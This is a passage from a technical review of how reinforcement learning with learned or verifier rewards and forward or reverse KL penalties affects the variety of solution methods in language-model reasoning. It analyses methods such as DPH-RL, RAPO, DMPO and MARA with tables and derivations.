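When the discriminator cannot detect the method, it also doesn't reward the policy for recovering one it has lost. In RARO, the expert's 60/39 split has no influence because the critic never receives an expert's chain of thought. The remaining variety depends on the starting model and how training changes it. Of the five designs, only GAD gives a method a higher reward simply because the policy underuses it, through the same comparison that penalizes new methods.

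Fanconi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Chi and colleagues do not count how many distinct solution methods remain after training. The closest measurements are of writing. Damani and colleagues labeled 200 generated stories by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and found more variety with VARL than with the verifier-style reward alone, which here was another model's preference. Bou and colleagues report that RAL preserved the semantic diversity of scientific abstracts.

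Gains from choosing among 16 samples are only indirect evidence. With R-AIRL, picking the trace with the highest reward instead of a random one improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. With RARO, a knockout tournament judged by the critic raised accuracy on Countdown from 54.4% to 75.0%, and on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4% for the 7B model. These gains show that the samples for some problems include both right and wrong answers, and that the critic can often distinguish them. The accuracy after selection is also a lower bound on pass@16, because the critic can pick a correct answer only if at least one of the 16 samples has one.

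Like pass@k, such a gain does not show whether the correct answers came from different methods. With a perfect critic, a policy that always uses algebra but makes an arithmetic slip in 40% of its traces would go from 60% to almost 100%, while a policy that alternates between algebra and geometry and never makes a mistake would gain nothing. R-AIRL's largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, came from the dense policy that had done so badly on GSM8K, which left many mistakes to filter out. The gain also depends on the critic's quality. In the tests with corrupted traces, it rose from 8 to 18 points while pass@1 stayed at 56%.

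Researchers could repeat Dang and colleagues' count of distinct operation sequences on GSM8K with policies trained using R-AIRL. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) uses an external language model during training to check whether alternative solutions are both valid and distinct, in order to select new ones for the policy to learn. For harder problems, researchers could use the same check to compare a policy's methods before and after adversarial training.

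## Forward and reverse KL in reinforcement learning for reasoning: measured effects on solution variety

GAIL, AIRL, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the language-model methods derived from them build rewards in different ways, but all use reinforcement learning to train the policy on that reward. For language models, this step usually includes a reverse-KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy. If reinforcement learning reduces the variety of solutions, it does so for these imitation methods too. Most measurements of this effect come from training with a verifier, so they don't depend on the quality of a learned reward.

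Since 2025, several papers have attributed a loss of variety to reverse KL and replaced it with forward KL or something close to it. Scores have mostly improved, but the experiments usually change other things besides the direction of the KL.

### The expert, the reference and the tilted reference

The term "reverse KL" doesn't specify which distribution the policy is compared with. Papers on this subject use at least three: the expert, the reference policy, and the tilted reference. The tilted reference is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward/β, and it is the optimum of training with a reverse-KL penalty.

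In the distance problem, the reference policy wrote algebra 90% of the time, and tilting it toward valid solutions removed most of the blends. The table gives the reverse KL from two policies to each target.

| Target | Algebra, geometry, blend | Collapsed policy (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Exact copy of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Reference | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
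| Tilted reference | 0.938, 0.052, 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The collapsed policy matches the tilted reference very closely but matches the expert poorly. Even a policy that matched the expert perfectly would lose most of its geometric solutions if it continued training on this reward and penalty. The loss would come from the target rather than the direction of the KL divergence, since forward KL to the tilted reference has the same optimum.

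### Rehearsing the reference's correct answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replace the penalty toward the reference. Their method, DPH-RL, works as follows in its forward-KL version:

1. The reference policy answers each training question eight times.
2. Questions that it gets right at least six times (seven for Qwen models) form a mastered set. The reference answers each of these once more, and the answer goes into storage if it is correct.
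3. On the remaining questions, the policy trains on the verifier's reward with no penalty.
4. On the mastered set, the policy minimizes forward KL from the reference, estimated from the stored answers.

The last step amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier correct work. It doesn't require running the reference policy during training.

To measure variety, the team built a model that wrote SQL queries in five styles. After training it further, they sampled 32 answers per question and identified each answer's style by its opening words. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style. With forward KL, the model kept far more of the variety. Of the papers on forward KL discussed here, this one measures variety most directly, although a style that can be recognized by its opening words may be closer to phrasing than to a solution method.

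The larger experiments measured pass@k. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a set of questions to be answered in SQL, and also tested it on Spider, a similar set not used in training. In this paper's α-divergences, α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL, the opposite of the convention in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
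|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL have nearly the same pass@16. On Spider, forward KL scores five points higher than reverse KL, which does no better than no penalty. The gap is larger on mathematics, which was not part of the models' SQL training. Average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks was 61.0% with forward KL and 48.5% with reverse KL, compared with 60.4% before training.

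That looks more like protection against forgetting than a gain in the number of methods per problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues also compared which problems the model could solve before and after training, and the forward-KL version retained more of those it could already solve. A model can forget the only method it had for a problem, so retaining more problems doesn't show that it has more methods for each.

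The comparison also changes where the KL penalty applies. The reverse-KL penalty applied to every training question, whereas DPH-RL applied forward KL only to correct answers on mastered questions and used no KL penalty on the rest. The rows for α = 0.2 and α = 0.8 are a fairer test because they use the same split and penalty weight. Moving toward forward KL raised pass@16 by 1.3 points on BIRD and 3.5 on Spider.

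This may be because a divergence close to reverse KL does little to restore a stored answer that has become unlikely under the policy. Let u be the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference's. The loss pushes that probability back up with a strength proportional to (u^(1−α) − u)/α. When the answer is 100 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, this expression equals 0.08 at α = 0.2, which is closer to reverse KL, and 0.49 at α = 0.8. Under the forward-KL loss, −ln u, the corresponding value is always 1.

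More rehearsal preserved more variety. When the team applied both the JS loss and the usual reward to all the training questions, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on BIRD and 90.3% on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without any penalty.

### When a reverse-KL penalty has a forward-KL gradient

The baseline called "reverse KL" may not follow the gradient of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. The reason is a common formula for the penalty on each sampled token,

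u − 1 − ln u

where u is now the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Its average over the policy's samples is exactly the reverse KL. But training usually differentiates the formula with the sampled token held fixed. The derivative with respect to ln q is 1 − u, and averaging over the samples gives

Σ q(1 − u)∇ln q = −Σ reference × ∇ln q

which is the gradient of forward KL.

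Li, Zhou and colleagues describe their reverse-KL baseline as consistent with the standard GRPO implementation. If it used this formula, the baseline and DPH-RL both followed forward-KL gradients. They would then differ only in the source of their training text, since the baseline used the policy's own samples and DPH-RL used stored correct answers. A solution method that the policy no longer samples can still appear among the stored answers.

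*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that this estimator and a simpler one gave different results, especially for forward KL. In its mathematics experiments on the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reverse KL worked better than forward KL. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than was useful.

### Flattening the reference

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, wanted the policy to solve problems that the reference could not. Their method, RAPO, repeats this loop:

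1. The policy writes eight solutions to each question, and a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. RAPO flattens the reference by raising its next-token probabilities to a power below 1 and rescaling them to sum to one. In one version, the power is 0.83 for a correct solution and 0.45 for a wrong one.
3. The policy update combines the GRPO objective with a forward-KL penalty toward the flattened reference and an entropy bonus.

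For example, a 90/10 choice between two tokens becomes 86/14 after a correct solution and 73/27 after a wrong one, so the penalty encourages more exploration where the model failed.

A softmax never gives a trace exactly zero probability, so for language models the argument for forward KL can apply only to traces that are very unlikely under the reference. The argument is that a reverse-KL penalty rules out any trace with zero probability under the reference, while forward KL with an entropy bonus can give it some probability. RAPO also estimates the forward KL from the policy's own samples, so the penalty does not protect a solution method that is missing from those samples.

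Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives pass@1024. "Forward KL" is a simpler version of RAPO that does not flatten the reference.

| Training | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
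| GRPO, reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| RAPO | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The simpler version comes closest to testing the effect of KL direction, and its results are mixed. With the 7B model, forward KL scores 14 points higher on one examination and almost 6 points lower on the other. Each examination has about 30 problems, so these differences amount to roughly four and two problems, respectively. The paper's headline gains use whichever of its two versions did better on each examination.

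RAPO solved some problems that the 7B base model failed in all 2,048 attempts. On those problems, its pass@1024 was 35% for 2024 and 48% for 2025, compared with 25% and 17% for reverse KL. But the base model's overall scores imply at most six such problems in 2024 and ten in 2025. The team did not count solution methods. They report that RAPO's advantage shrinks when only a few samples are available.

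### Matching rewards within a group of samples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, direct their criticism at a different reverse KL, the one from the policy to a distribution proportional to exp(reward/α). The reference plays no part in this target, and α here is a temperature. Forward KL to the same target would require samples from it, which are not available, so their method, DMPO, approximates it within each group of eight sampled traces:

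1. Each trace gets a target share proportional to exp(reward/α).
2. Each trace also gets a policy share, proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token.
3. Training adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

The loss uses squared error for stability, because a forward-KL loss would divide by the policy's share and could produce very large gradients when that share is tiny.

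Averaging over tokens removes the bias against long traces, but it also hides most of the imbalance between methods. Suppose a group has eight correct traces, seven using algebra and one using geometry, and the geometric trace is 18 times less likely than each of the others. That difference is 2.9 nats, or 0.006 nats per token over 500 tokens, so the geometric trace gets a policy share of 12.4% against a target of 12.5%. The loss is almost zero even though the policy is much more likely to use algebra. At zero loss, the token-averaged shares are proportional to exp(reward/α), but the sampling probabilities need not be, contrary to the paper's claim.

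A target of this kind can also give too much weight to bad answers. The best settings had α near 1. A valid solution as good as the reference solver's received a reward of 1.1, and an invalid one in the right format received 0.1. With these values, the invalid solutions in a group with four of each would have a target share of 27%, which the GRPO term has to counteract.

Li, Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten hard optimization tasks, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. Their main measure, the quality ratio, compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on the text version, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on a version with images, compared with 38.4%. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

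These are useful gains, but the quality ratio measures variety only indirectly, on the reasoning that a policy which settles early on one kind of solution will miss better ones. A policy that always wrote the same excellent tour would still score perfectly. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO late in training, which the paper interprets as "structured diversity". Replacing the squared error with a JS divergence gave a quality ratio of 38.6%, about the same as GRPO's. If covering modes were the whole explanation for DMPO's gains, the JS version should have helped more.

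### The objection that the optimum is already collapsed

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that maximizing reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues extend the criticism to training with a KL penalty. They find that under common settings a perfectly optimized policy would have little variety, whichever KL the penalty used.

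For a reverse-KL penalty of strength β, the optimal probabilities of any two traces satisfy

ln(q₁/q₂) = ln(reference₁/reference₂) + (reward₁ − reward₂)/β

When two correct methods earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio between them, which is 18 to 1 in the distance problem. Weakening the penalty doesn't shift this ratio toward geometry.

The same is true of a forward-KL penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits either KL into three parts: a difference in the total probability of correct traces, a difference in proportions among correct traces, and a difference in proportions among incorrect ones. A verifier's reward depends only on the total. The optimal policy therefore makes the other two parts zero by keeping the reference's proportions. With a reward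 of 1 for valid traces and β = 0.1, the optima are:

| Penalty | Algebra | Geometry | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.000002 |
| Forward KL | 0.943 | 0.052 | 0.005 |

Forward KL preserved the blend. The paper proves that penalizing the whole policy in either direction leaves a gap in correctness, and here the gap is much larger for forward KL. Penalizing only changes in the relative probabilities of correct traces would avoid this gap, but it would still discourage the policy from moving away from the reference's 18-to-1 ratio between them.

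Unequal rewards cause a different problem. If two traces are equally likely under the reference and one has a reward 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the optimal policy makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely. The table gives algebra's share of the correct traces in the optimal policy when geometry has a reward of 1 and algebra has a reward of 0.9.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
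|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | under 10⁻⁴² | 0.009 |

With the reverse-KL penalty, the two methods are equally likely only at β = 0.1/ln 18, or about 0.035. A somewhat stronger penalty favors algebra, and a somewhat weaker one nearly eliminates it. Changing β therefore mainly changes which method dominates, rather than how varied the solutions are.

The table also shows a limit to the objection. Both optima concentrate on geometry as β falls, but at β = 0.001 forward KL still leaves algebra a share of nearly 1%, enough to appear in about 44% of batches of 64 samples. With reverse KL it would never appear. The forward-KL column uses a formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, β × reference/(Λ − reward), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. They write in their abstract that coverage depends "primarily" on factors other than the type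 of KL. The qualifier is needed because the type of KL, though it doesn't affect the balance between equally rewarded methods, has a large effect on how completely a slightly worse method disappears.

They also prove that, except in trivial cases, reward maximization with a forward-KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. This weakens the argument, made for both DPH-RL and RAPO, that such a penalty produces the usual mode-covering behavior. DPH-RL's loss on its mastered questions is a forward KL, since it omits the reward there, but its target is a filtered sample of the reference.

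### Changing the target

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the reward so that the optimum covers every good trace. Their method, MARA, finds the correct trace in a batch that is most likely under the reference and uses it as an anchor. Every other trace above a reward threshold receives the anchor's reward plus

β × (ln reference(anchor) − ln reference(trace))

In the distance problem, geometry would earn 2.89β more than algebra, which exactly cancels the reference's preference.

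They tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary KL penalties of several strengths, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers almost equally often.

MARA has two problems with long solutions that it doesn't have when the whole answer is one digit. It equalizes probability across complete traces, so a method that can be worded in many ways would get more of the total probability, as in plain maximum entropy. It would also give a bonus to correct but rambling solutions, because they have low probability under the reference model.

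*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward by the outcome's probability under the current policy, so that the optimal policy samples outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Adding a KL penalty then only moves the policy between that distribution and the reference policy.

### Losing a method on the way to the optimum

The experiment with answers 1 and 2 doesn't quite support the theory. When both answers earn equal reward, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy, so it should still produce both unless the reference almost never produced one of them. The runs that settled on 2 did so even though the reference gave 1 a higher probability. The optimal policy explains why training doesn't promote a rare method, but something else must explain why a method disappears.

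Ordinary gradient ascent can do it. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the reward signal depends only on whether a trace is correct, so the objective is indifferent to how the policy divides its probability among correct traces. The path of training isn't indifferent, though. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each kind of trace and starts at the reference's (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). A gradient step on the average reward changes each logit in proportion to

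q × (reward − average reward)

Algebra's logit rises by 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 and geometry's by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, simply because the policy writes algebra more often. When the blend has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio of algebra to geometry has grown from 18 to about 56, and geometry has fallen from 5% to 1.7%.

This happens with exact gradients, equal rewards and no penalty. Sampling adds random drift, which could explain the runs that settled on 2. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward the reference's, but at β = 0.001 the pull is weak. Variety can therefore fall well below what the optimum would allow, and a stronger penalty or a store of old answers can help even if it leaves the optimum's proportions unchanged. (It doesn't always. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* tried six penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3 on a graph task, and none achieved as good a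 balance of correctness and variety as replaying stored solutions.)

### Changing the direction with the target held fixed

A better test of KL direction would fix the target distribution before varying the divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* does this by removing the reference model's wrong answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. In the distance problem, the target would be 94.7% algebra and 5.3% geometry. The paper then trains models toward such targets with α-divergences that range from forward to reverse KL.

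In theorem proving in Lean, where a computer can check every proof, the choice of divergence controlled the trade-off between precision and coverage. The method also achieved better coverage than every earlier method in the comparison. This is stronger evidence for the effect of KL direction than any of the penalty experiments, and it fits the general rule that different divergences favor different policies when the policy can't match its target exactly. Even so, the best possible outcome is to keep the reference's variety.

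*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the direction of KL matters when measuring a policy's distance to the filtered reference. As the weight β on a reverse-KL penalty approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered reference in forward KL. But the reverse KL between the two stays infinite at every positive β, because the optimal policy always gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered reference gives them none.

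### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The formulas for the optimal policy apply to any fixed reward, including a learned one. A critic that outputs a continuous score will rarely give two correct methods the same reward, so small reward gaps are likely to be a worse problem than with a verifier, especially under a penalty as weak as RARO's.

A GAIL or AIRL reward changes during training, and a discriminator that can recognize the solution method keeps shifting the optimum back toward the expert. The analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues therefore applies to training against a frozen reward, not to the equilibrium of training the policy and discriminator together.

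The reference policy also has to be chosen carefully in imitation, because it is often a clone of the expert. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined robot policies whose reference was fitted to demonstrations. The experiment fixed the reference's average action, which earned 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only the reference's variance. As the variance approached zero, making the reference nearly certain of its action, the KL terms and gradients exploded, and returns fell or stopped improving. A language model fine-tuned for too long on one solution per problem could cause a similar difficulty when used as the reference, because the reverse-KL penalty would punish any departure from the memorized method very heavily.

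Demonstrations make DPH-RL simpler, because an imitator could store the expert's traces instead of correct answers from the reference policy. The extra loss would then be behavior cloning, which would draw the policy toward the expert's proportions of solutions, whereas the methods in the papers on penalties and filtering preserve the reference policy's proportions. MARA would be riskier with a learned reward, because any wrong trace that the critic scored above the threshold would get a bonus for being unusual.

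GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA with a learned reward, but that reward model judged the quality of chat responses and did not come from expert demonstrations. On a test of open-ended questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.9 with a standard reinforcement learning method, 4.1 with MARA and a reverse-KL penalty, and 4.6 with MARA and forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so this is at best weak evidence that forward KL produces more variety than reverse KL.

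The main experiments with DPH-RL, RAPO and DMPO all used verifiers, and Li, Li and colleagues call the extension to learned rewards an open problem. None of the three studies compared forward and reverse KL with the same samples, target and penalty strength and counted the mathematical methods that survived. Such a comparison would be informative with a verifier alone. Repeating it with a critic trained on demonstrations, first frozen and then still learning, would also measure how much of the lost variety the critic can restore.
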